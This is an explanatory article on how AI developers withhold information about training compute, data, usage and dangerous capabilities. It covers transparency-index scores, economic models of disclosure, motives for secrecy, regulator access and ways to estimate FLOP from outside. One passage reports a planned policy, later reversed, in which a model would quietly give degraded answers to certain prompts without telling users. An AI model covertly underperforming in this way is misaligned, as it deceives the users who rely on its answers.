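# Corporate secrecy in AI development and public oversight of compute and capabilities

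## What AI companies disclose and what they withhold

Corporate secrecy in AI development is the practice, common among companies that train large AI models, of withholding information about how they build those models, where the models are used and what they can do. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Their main products are foundation models, which are large systems trained on very broad collections of text and often images or sound. Chat assistants, coding tools and many other applications run on these models. Governments now regulate some of them, investors finance them and other businesses build on them, and all three groups depend on information that originates with the developers.

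AI developers publish test scores, terms of use and safety policies. They also publish system cards for many but not all releases, sometimes late. A system card is the developer's own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Developers publish much less about the resources used to develop a model and about what happens to it after release.

### Three kinds of information

Companies seldom publish figures for the computing power, data, algorithms, staff and money that go into building a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a recurring survey of how much developers disclose, found that only two of thirteen companies gave the cost of their main model. They were IBM and Writer, an American firm that sells AI to businesses. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing, $2 million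 for trial runs to choose the training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for the training and experiments that followed. Because the final pre-training run took only a fifth of the money, its size alone would not reveal most of what IBM spent.

Integration means building a model into a company's own research and operations, or into another organisation's systems. The open questions are how many people use a model, for what, in which firms and government offices, and how much of the developer's own work the model does before the public has heard of it. Anthropic has published an analysis of one million consumer conversations with its Claude models, and Wan and colleagues single out this analysis as unusually open. But they found no company that gave detailed statistics on how much its main model is used.

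Risk-relevant capabilities are things a model can do that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone write malicious software or make a biological weapon, together with the test evidence for or against them. Companies publish more about capabilities in general than about the dangerous ones. Twelve of the thirteen companies released capability test results with their models, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

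### Training compute and compute thresholds

Regulators and researchers ask about training compute more than any other input. It is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. Large training runs today use more than 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders care about this number because it gives a rough forecast of how good a model will be. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make its average error, the loss, smaller. The loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the curve as

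L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the developer fits to smaller models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, while c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. If b were −0.05, for instance (a value chosen only for illustration), ten times the compute would cut the reducible part of the error by about 11%. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with a small fraction of GPT-4's compute, made its forecast shortly after the big run began, and found that the final loss landed very close to it.

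Loss is an abstract quantity, and predicting useful or dangerous abilities from it is less reliable. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. Most were close, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The HumanEval forecasts also covered only OpenAI's own models, all trained in the same way. Compute is a less reliable guide to ability when comparing models from different companies, because better algorithms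 achieve more with the same number of operations. Researchers therefore sometimes speak of effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations to account for better algorithms.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on the developer. Legislators use raw training compute because a developer can calculate it before the model is built or tested. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses 10^26, ten times as much, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. Checking whether a model has crossed either threshold requires its training compute figure, which most leading developers no longer publish.

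### Who may know a fact

A description of information as secret should specify who it is secret from, because one group may routinely know what another can't find out. Suppose a developer trains a model on rented chips. Its engineers know the FLOP count. The cloud company knows the number and type of chips and how long they were used, which is nearly the same information. Investors may have seen the budget under a confidentiality agreement, and a regulator may have the FLOP count in a confidential filing. An outside evaluator under contract may have had weeks of access to the model without learning how much compute was used to train it, and the public may have only a launch announcement.

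Suppliers, outside evaluators and regulators may know things about AI companies that the public does not. In 2024 OpenAI told the compilers of the transparency index that its compute provider was Microsoft Azure. In 2025 it gave no answer, though whoever supplied the machines still knew. Five of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index name the outside parties they hire to assess risk. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba do not, so the public cannot tell whether a contracted evaluator knows more about those four than the public does. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires foundation model developers to disclose little to the public specifically. The code of practice that accompanies the Act only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented.

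Sometimes the developer does not have the information. A company that trains a model on someone else's servers may need the server owner to tell it how much energy the training used. IBM and Writer, which sell models for other businesses to deploy, say they lack data from those businesses on how much people use the models and for what purposes. A company can still earn the point on the index by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it. Explaining that a contract forbids disclosure generally earns the point too. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a company left an entry blank because it lacked the information or because it chose to withhold it.

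### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

In 2020 OpenAI described its largest language model, GPT-3, in an ordinary research paper. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced the model in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each size, it listed the number of layers, their width, the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The paper also had sections on training data and energy use, and an appendix on the total compute used to train GPT-3 and other language models.

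Two years later such numbers were still easy to find. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) includes a table that lists the training compute of the largest GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, alongside figures for Google's LaMDA and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Readers can check the GPT-3 figure using two others in the same row. Multiplying 175 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, and by roughly six operations per parameter per token, gives 3.15 × 10^23. Every model in the table falls below the threshold the EU later set, since even the largest entry, PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24, is only a quarter of it.

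The GPT-4 report of March 2023 broke with this practice. It says that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback. It says it will give no further details on architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which omission, so readers cannot tell whether it withheld the hardware details, for example, for safety or to keep them from rivals.

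The GPT-4 Technical Report withholds absolute compute figures even in its graphs. It shows the full curve relating loss to compute, but OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see how smoothly performance improved and how much less compute the smaller test models used, but not the actual amount for any model. Although OpenAI withheld these figures from the public, the report announced a plan to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise the company on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

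### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best measure of disclosure across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in October 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would count and (since 2025) an example of a satisfactory answer. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build the model ("upstream"), 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its distribution, use and impact ("downstream").

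The index team first asks each company to write a report on its disclosures, and compiles one from public sources if an important developer declines. Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to give its first response, and the exchanges that followed raised the average score by nearly 10 points. A company's score therefore reflects its willingness to engage with the team as well as what it had already published.

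Each point counts equally toward a company's total. All thirteen companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, and each of those counts as much as disclosing the FLOP figure for the final training run. No indicator directly covers how far a company's own research depends on its models, so even a company with a perfect score could leave that part of integration undisclosed.

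The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for Midjourney and xAI. The last column below shows how many of the nine compute indicators each company satisfied. These indicators cover the compute of the final run, compute including experiments, duration, hardware, provider, energy, carbon, water, and the division of compute among internal teams.

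| Company | Model scored in 2025 | Total score (of 100) | Compute indicators (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 |
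| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 1 |

On average, the companies satisfied 26% of the compute indicators. Without IBM and Writer, the average drops to about 12%, or roughly one indicator each. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each satisfied one, the compute provider indicator, by disclosing that they run their own machines. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run, the number that the legal thresholds are based on.

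Wan and colleagues take the wide spread as evidence that secrecy is mostly a matter of choice, since one company's full answers show that nothing about the industry forces others to withhold theirs. This is fair up to a point, but IBM and Writer put the cost of their models at about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively, and a full account of a model that size reveals little that a frontier developer would want. They also observe that the models with the largest training compute, as estimated by the research group Epoch, come from the developers that disclose least about it. The index therefore shows that full disclosure is possible for small models, but not what frontier developers would lose by it.

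Companies that publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) can still withhold other information. AI21 Labs and IBM release weights and score well on transparency, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also released theirs and ranked in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

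### How much of the fall is real

Much of the drop in the average score from 58 to about 41 comes from a change in which companies were scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covered fourteen developers and the 2025 edition thirteen, with only nine in both. Based on the published scores, those nine averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of roughly 6 points, or about a third of the total drop. The five companies that left after 2024 had scored above the average, and their departure accounts for about 3 more points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the mean by about another 8.

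Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies in that group scored lower and two scored higher. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, and the other four lost fewer than 10 each. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16.

Even the 6 points are an imprecise measure of behaviour, because the test changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of older ones and 9 were identical. Many of the reworked ones were stricter. Under the old rules a company could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", while the new rules require a list of the capabilities the developer specifically optimised for. Mistral and Anthropic also prepared their own reports in 2024 but left them to the index team in 2025, and the team's reports scored around half as high as those written by companies.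 Some of that gap arises because companies can reveal unpublished facts in their own reports, and some because companies that decline to write one tend to be less open anyway. Mistral had also switched its flagship from a model with public weights to a closed one.

The firmest evidence of a retreat is therefore the set of cases in which a company answered a question in 2024 and declined to answer it a year later:

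- AI21 Labs had given the training compute of its model (6.00 × 10^23 FLOP), its energy use and the size of its training data. In 2025 it gave none of these, although it remained the third most open company in the index.
- OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider.
- Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it named the chip type and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. The index counts this as a loss, though for anyone trying to work out training compute the chip-hours are arguably the more useful figure.

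These cases are too few to give a rate of decline, but they do not depend on which companies were added to the sample. They also followed a year of wider disclosure. In 2024, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and several revealed their FLOP counts for the first time, largely because the index team had asked them to. In 2025, 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

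No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a 13 October article in a Brazilian business magazine, still reports the third edition's results. Narrower evidence from this year shows little sign of a recovery. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's separate AI Index, developers in 2025 most often released notable models through an API, which lets customers send queries without receiving the model, and few released their training code.

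Wan and colleagues had expected disclosure of training data to improve, since the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that as of March 2026 they had found no such summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found five from other developers, mostly open-source projects, and judged four of them adequate. They conclude that well-funded laboratories could produce adequate summaries too. Their search took place five months before penalties under the Act began to apply, so it shows only what companies did when they faced no penalty for failing to publish.

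## Why a company keeps its inputs and spending secret

A company that faces no penalty for silence publishes only the information it expects to benefit from publishing. Economists began to model this choice around 1980, usually for a firm and its shareholders. Their first major result suggests that silence should not last, which makes the silence of AI companies somewhat puzzling.

### The unravelling result

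Suppose a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost. Buyers don't know the quality, but they know that the seller does. They assume a silent seller's product is about as good as the average among silent sellers, so any seller above that average gains by disclosing. As the better sellers disclose, the average among the silent ones falls, and more of them gain by disclosing. In the end everyone but the worst has disclosed, and buyers correctly read silence as bad news. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981.

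Suppose, for example, that each firm's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that investors price all silent firms at their average value. If every firm is silent, that price is 0.5. Firms worth more than 0.5 then disclose, which lowers the price of silent firms to 0.25. Firms worth more than 0.25 disclose next, the price drops to 0.125, and it keeps halving towards zero.

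*Discretionary disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) models a manager's decision to disclose information when disclosure is costly. The manager learns something about the firm's true value and picks a threshold, publishing news above it and withholding news below it. Zhu (2015) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that the threshold exists only because of the cost.

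In the example, let disclosure cost c and let t be the cut-off. The silent firms are those worth less than t, and investors price them at t/2. A firm worth exactly t ends up with t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. At the cut-off the two are equal:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Cut-off (t) | Share of firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
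| 0 | 0 | none | – |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | all | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs 0.2, a firm worth 0.3 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 0.1, while investors price a silent firm at 0.2. If disclosure costs 0.5, even the best possible firm gains nothing by disclosing, because it would keep 0.5, the same price investors pay for a silent firm.

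Disclosing information can cost a company more than the expense of preparing a document. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows. This definition covers a training method that rivals could copy but mostly excludes scores on public tests. Dye used the distinction between proprietary and nonproprietary information to explain why managers disclose selectively.

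### Where the example fits AI companies badly

Both the example and Dye's theory assume that firms can prove what they disclose. An AI company can announce that it trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but outsiders cannot directly check the figure, and a rival that used a tenth as much could announce the same number. The announcement therefore does little to raise the company's price.

The example also assumes that investors know the firm has the information. Dye in 1985, and Jung and Kwon in 1988, dropped that assumption and found that unravelling can stop even when disclosure is free, because investors can't tell a firm with bad news from one with no news. Lack of information is a poor excuse for withholding training compute, which a developer must know at least roughly to plan and pay for a run. It is a better excuse for not disclosing dangerous capabilities, because a company may not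 have tested for them.

A higher v is good news to everyone, but a higher compute figure is ambiguous. An investor might take it as a sign of ambition or of waste, and an EU official would see that the model had crossed the 10^25 threshold. A low figure could mean the company is weak or unusually efficient. If outsiders can't tell which companies would want to hide their figures, they can't conclude much when a company does so.

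Private investors, rather than the public, often set an AI company's valuation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts the money Anthropic had raised before its stock market filing at $141 billion. Investors providing sums that large can ask for figures under a confidentiality agreement. Unravelling, in which companies disclose because investors treat silence as a bad sign, may well have happened in private, without the company publishing anything.

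The assumption of a fixed disclosure cost is probably the worst fit, because it implies that the strongest firms disclose and the weakest hide, yet the developers with the largest models disclose the least about compute. An alternative assumption is that disclosure costs a fraction k of the firm's value v, because rivals gain more from a better recipe. A firm that discloses then keeps (1 − k)v. If k is below one half, the firm at any cut-off t does better by disclosing, since (1 − k)t is more than the t/2 it would get by staying silent, and the market unravels to full openness as before. If k is above one half, openness is fragile, because once a few of the weakest firms go silent, the firms just above them do better by joining them, and this continues up the range until nobody discloses.

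That loosely matches what happened between the GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report, when the commercial value of a training recipe rose sharply and the industry mostly stopped publishing. The match is loose because OpenAI, one of the leaders, became secretive early, and because nobody has measured k.

### Sparing rivals the failed experiments

Competition is the motive that companies state most openly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives two reasons why the company cannot share everything relevant to its safety work with the public: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave competition and safety together as reasons for one long list of omissions, while Anthropic separates the two and lists compute as commercially sensitive.

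Rivals would want to know a company's inputs and spending because most of the work of finding a good training method goes into testing methods that fail. IBM spent as much on trial runs for one small model as on the final pre-training run. A competitor that learned which settings worked in the trials could skip many of them.

Some compute figures reveal more to competitors than others. A single total, read next to the model's public test scores, shows how much compute was enough to reach that level. A rival that needed three times as much would learn that a better method exists, but not what it is. A breakdown of the total into pre-training, later training and experiments would show which kinds of work the developer had prioritized. The learning rates, data mixtures and abandoned runs would be even more useful to a rival. The competitive argument for secrecy is strong for methods, fairly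 strong for the breakdown and weakest for the total, which is the number that compute thresholds use. The argument also weakens as a figure ages, since the total for a model two generations old is of little use to a competitor. Anthropic's phrase covers all of these without distinguishing between them.

The companies' conduct suggests that their stated concern about rivals is sincere. In 2024, Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. Anthropic told him that it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. The head of another large AI company looked at him as if he were crazy when he asked about publishing its discoveries.

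According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry proprietary information to competitors. The companies and evaluators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

However, a company may label information as intellectual property when it is only commercially sensitive. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the five redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that Anthropic had justified four of them as intellectual property protection (METR, 2026). It judged the labels appropriate overall, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

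### Suppliers and investors

An AI developer buys computing power from a few very large sellers, some of which also compete with it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for infrastructure, citing the company's S-1, the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned in the filing that the big cloud companies offer their own AI models and might favour them, including in access to computing capacity.

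A developer that buys from several suppliers has a reason to keep its needs secret. Each supplier knows what it has sold the developer, but not what the others have sold, at what price, or how soon the developer will run short. If the developer published its total use and its plans, each supplier could subtract its own sales and estimate how badly the developer needed the next contract. This is an inference from the structure of the market. No AI company appears to have publicly given this reason for secrecy, though a company bargaining this way would be unlikely to disclose it.

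Anthropic's IPO filing reduced any protection the company got from keeping its spending secret. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. Suppliers also disclose some information, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those sellers' filings only as part of much larger totals.

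Companies also worry about what their figures will lead investors to expect. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. An outsider who knew both the compute bill and the volume of use could estimate how much the company makes on each query, and could see early when growth fell behind its commitments. Investors can also misread raw figures. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Thezvi attributes about $72 billion of the accounting charges to the company's rising value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. Thezvi puts cash flow for the same period at positive $3.9 billion.

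Anthropic's S-1 contained no third-quarter results, and some observers concluded that the company was hiding them. Mowshowitz thinks they were missing because the company could not have prepared full statements to the required standard in 26 days. Investors in public markets do read silence as bad news, which is the inference behind the "unravelling" argument. A company that starts to publish a figure will therefore find it awkward to stop, which gives a cautious finance department a reason not to start.

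### Copyright claims over training data

The legal motive for keeping training data secret may matter as much as the competitive one. Authors who sue an AI company have to show that it copied their works, and a published list of its sources would supply some of the proof. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, Bartz v. Anthropic, according to Wan and colleagues. The company also listed copyright disputes over training among the risks in its S-1.

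Anthropic's public account of its training data is consistent with a wish to limit legal exposure, but equally consistent with a wish to protect a competitive advantage. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors' work, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The card does not identify the individual works a claimant would look for. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* (2025), an analysis of seven leading models by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives competitive advantage and legal exposure as the clearest explanation for silence on technical details. ARI inferred this from the scores, not from anything the companies told it.

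Most frontier developers withhold both their data sources and their compute. Copyright concerns cannot explain why they withhold compute, because a FLOP total does not identify any book or author. A company that withheld its data sources for fear of lawsuits could still publish its compute.

### Theft and misuse

Anthropic told prospective investors that hackers might gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models and finances. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), states or groups they sponsor might attack the company, spies might take jobs there under false identities, and outsiders might pressure employees to share what they know. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely these threats are, but it seems a reasonable description of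 what a frontier developer has to guard.

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for a model's weights, because someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards and without paying to train it. The argument is also strong for details of how the safeguards work and for instructions on getting past them. It is much weaker for resource figures. Knowing that a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train would not help anyone run or misuse it. A hostile government could use the figure to judge how far behind it was and how many chips it needed. That harm is real, but it is similar to the harm of a commercial rival knowing the figure.

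### Regulation and embarrassment

A company might also keep its inputs and spending secret because disclosing them would bring new rules or bad press. This motive is the hardest to document, because no company would volunteer it and more respectable motives would also explain the secrecy.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the incentive for secrecy can arise. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the system card that it would subtly lower the quality of the model's answers to prompts that appeared to be aimed at developing frontier language models, and that this would not be visible to users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interprets the measure as an attempt to stop rivals, especially in China, from using Claude to build competing models. Researchers and policy commentators objected fiercely, partly because the restriction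 would have distorted their tests. Within about a day, Anthropic changed the policy so that users who ask for such help get a weaker model and are told so.

The outcome was good for customers, but Anthropic faced the criticism only because it had described the plan. If it had left the sentence out, the restriction might have gone unnoticed for months.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell a security measure from an attempt to avoid scrutiny. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

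Withholding a FLOP total from the public doesn't exempt a company from duties under a compute threshold, because those duties depend on how much compute it used. But secrecy makes it harder for journalists, researchers and competitors to notice when a company has failed to make a required report.

### What a company gains by publishing

Technology companies used to publish their AI research mainly to recruit researchers. For about a decade, Albergotti writes, the companies attracted academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Papers brought the researchers scientific credit and the companies a reputation for good science. In that period Google published its paper on the Transformer design, which the whole industry then built on, including OpenAI with its GPT models. The race that followed the release of ChatGPT weakened this arrangement. Scientific credit now motivates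 companies to publish mainly where publishing does little commercial harm, as with Anthropic's safety research.

A second gain from openness is customers' trust. Businesses that build on a model need to know when it changes. ARI describes how Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet without explaining what had changed or giving it a new number, which confused developers so much that they named it "Claude 3.6" themselves. The Fable reversal shows that customers and researchers can force a company to be more open when they discover something that affects them directly. They mostly demand information about how the product behaves, and few customers need to know how much compute went into it.

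The remaining reason to publish inputs, taken from the disclosure models, is to show investors that the company is strong. AI companies constantly do this with test scores, which leaves them little reason to do it with a compute figure that costs more to reveal. If investors know only that a company's value lies between 0 and 1, a disclosure cost of 0.2 leaves 60% of companies willing to disclose. If investors already know from test scores that the value lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the same cost puts the cut-off for disclosure at 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, so no company in that range discloses anything further.

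### Developers that publish more

Companies that publish their inputs offer some evidence of which motives matter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave one explanation in a remark quoted by ARI: "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model." A company with other income loses less when rivals learn from what it publishes. ARI's January 2025 results fit this explanation. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 88.9 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 62.5, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 44.7 and xAI's Grok-2 scored 19.4. ARI considered whether larger companies simply have more people to write documentation, but noted that OpenAI published more when it was a small research laboratory. It cautioned that seven models are too few to settle the matter.

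Later evidence counts against this explanation. Meta's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by about half in 2025, even though the company still had its advertising business.

Open weights are also a poor guide to how much else a developer discloses, since some developers that release them score near the top of the index and others score in the bottom half. Anyone who downloads a model can read its architecture and size from the files, so the developer loses nothing by publishing those details. The files don't contain the training data, the failed runs or the amount of compute used, so an open-weight developer can keep these as secret as any other developer can.

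Customers seem to matter more. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which took the top three places, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank or hospital buying a model has its own lawyers and auditors, who ask where the data came from. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it scored slightly below the average. IBM and Writer have small models and had less to lose from openness than a frontier developer, so it is unclear whether they were open for that reason or because customers demanded it.

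The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but have no incentive to earn a high one. If so, public rankings can shame the worst performers into publishing a little, but will do little to get the leading developers to disclose their training compute.

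### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from a regulator

Most of the motives so far are reasons to keep information from rivals, thieves, suppliers or litigants. All of them can read a publication, but they see a confidential report to a regulator only if it leaks. The expected harm from such a report is therefore the harm from publication multiplied by the chance of a leak. If the harm from publication were 0.5 in the worked example, enough to stop every firm from publishing, and the chance of a leak were an illustrative 5%, the expected harm from a confidential report would be 0.025. On this reasoning, the security argument justifies withholding a great deal from the public but very little from a regulator that can keep secrets.

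Companies would still not volunteer this information to a regulator that kept it confidential. In the disclosure models, firms disclose information because investors reward them for it, and investors cannot react to a report they never see. Even if every company accepted that the risk was slight, they would gain almost nothing by reporting, so confidential reporting of compute probably has to be required by law.

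One objection to sharing this information with regulators and evaluators is that they do leak, and attackers can break into their systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Staff can also change jobs and take what they know to a competitor. A regulator with figures from every developer would be a more attractive target than any single company, because one successful attack would expose the whole industry's figures.

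Cloud suppliers that compete with a developer can already work out most of its compute figures, so sharing them with one more party that has good security adds only a little risk. Sharing weights adds more, because few people have access to them and a single theft would be very damaging.

Anthropic's own arrangements suggest that it accepts much of this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes six METR employees with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), in the French technology magazine Clubic, reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it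 generally tries to share even that, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work under binding agreements, and METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. Neither account lists compute among the barred categories. Anthropic may thus be willing to share information it considers too sensitive for the public with outsiders who sign the right agreements.

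However, Anthropic chose those outsiders itself, which it would not be able to do with a regulator. A month earlier, the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The refusal alone does not reveal a motive, but it shows that a government body with testing expertise could not count on access that depended on the company's consent.

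The risk of leaks affects how much a regulator should ask for. A breach that exposed a list of FLOP totals would embarrass some companies and help a few competitors slightly. If the regulator had also collected training methods or weights, the same breach could expose most of what the developers had spent billions to build.

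## Estimating training compute from outside

Until a regulator collects and publishes FLOP totals, everyone outside the companies has to estimate them. Researchers work either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips that trained it. When a developer has disclosed neither, they fall back on test scores, prices and leaks.

### From parameters and tokens

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly

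C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more.

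Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total, but this is weak confirmation because Meta may have used the same formula. Erben and colleagues also compared the result with a longer calculation that includes the work of relating tokens to one another in long passages. This gave 4.06 × 10^25, only 6 or 7% more.

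For sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, because the model uses only some of its parameters on each token. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives DeepSeek-R1 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the model's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

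Outsiders can read N from the files of an open-weight model, but not D. For closed models they usually have neither number.

### From chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies the peak speed of the chips, which their maker publishes, by the time they ran. Chips in a training run work well below their peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data, so the formula includes utilisation:

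C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the AI Act, works through the case of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. It assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind a public database of AI models, puts it at 30–50% for large runs, while Erben and colleagues allow 20–60%. The number format also matters, because using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so guessing the wrong format throws the estimate off by a factor of two.

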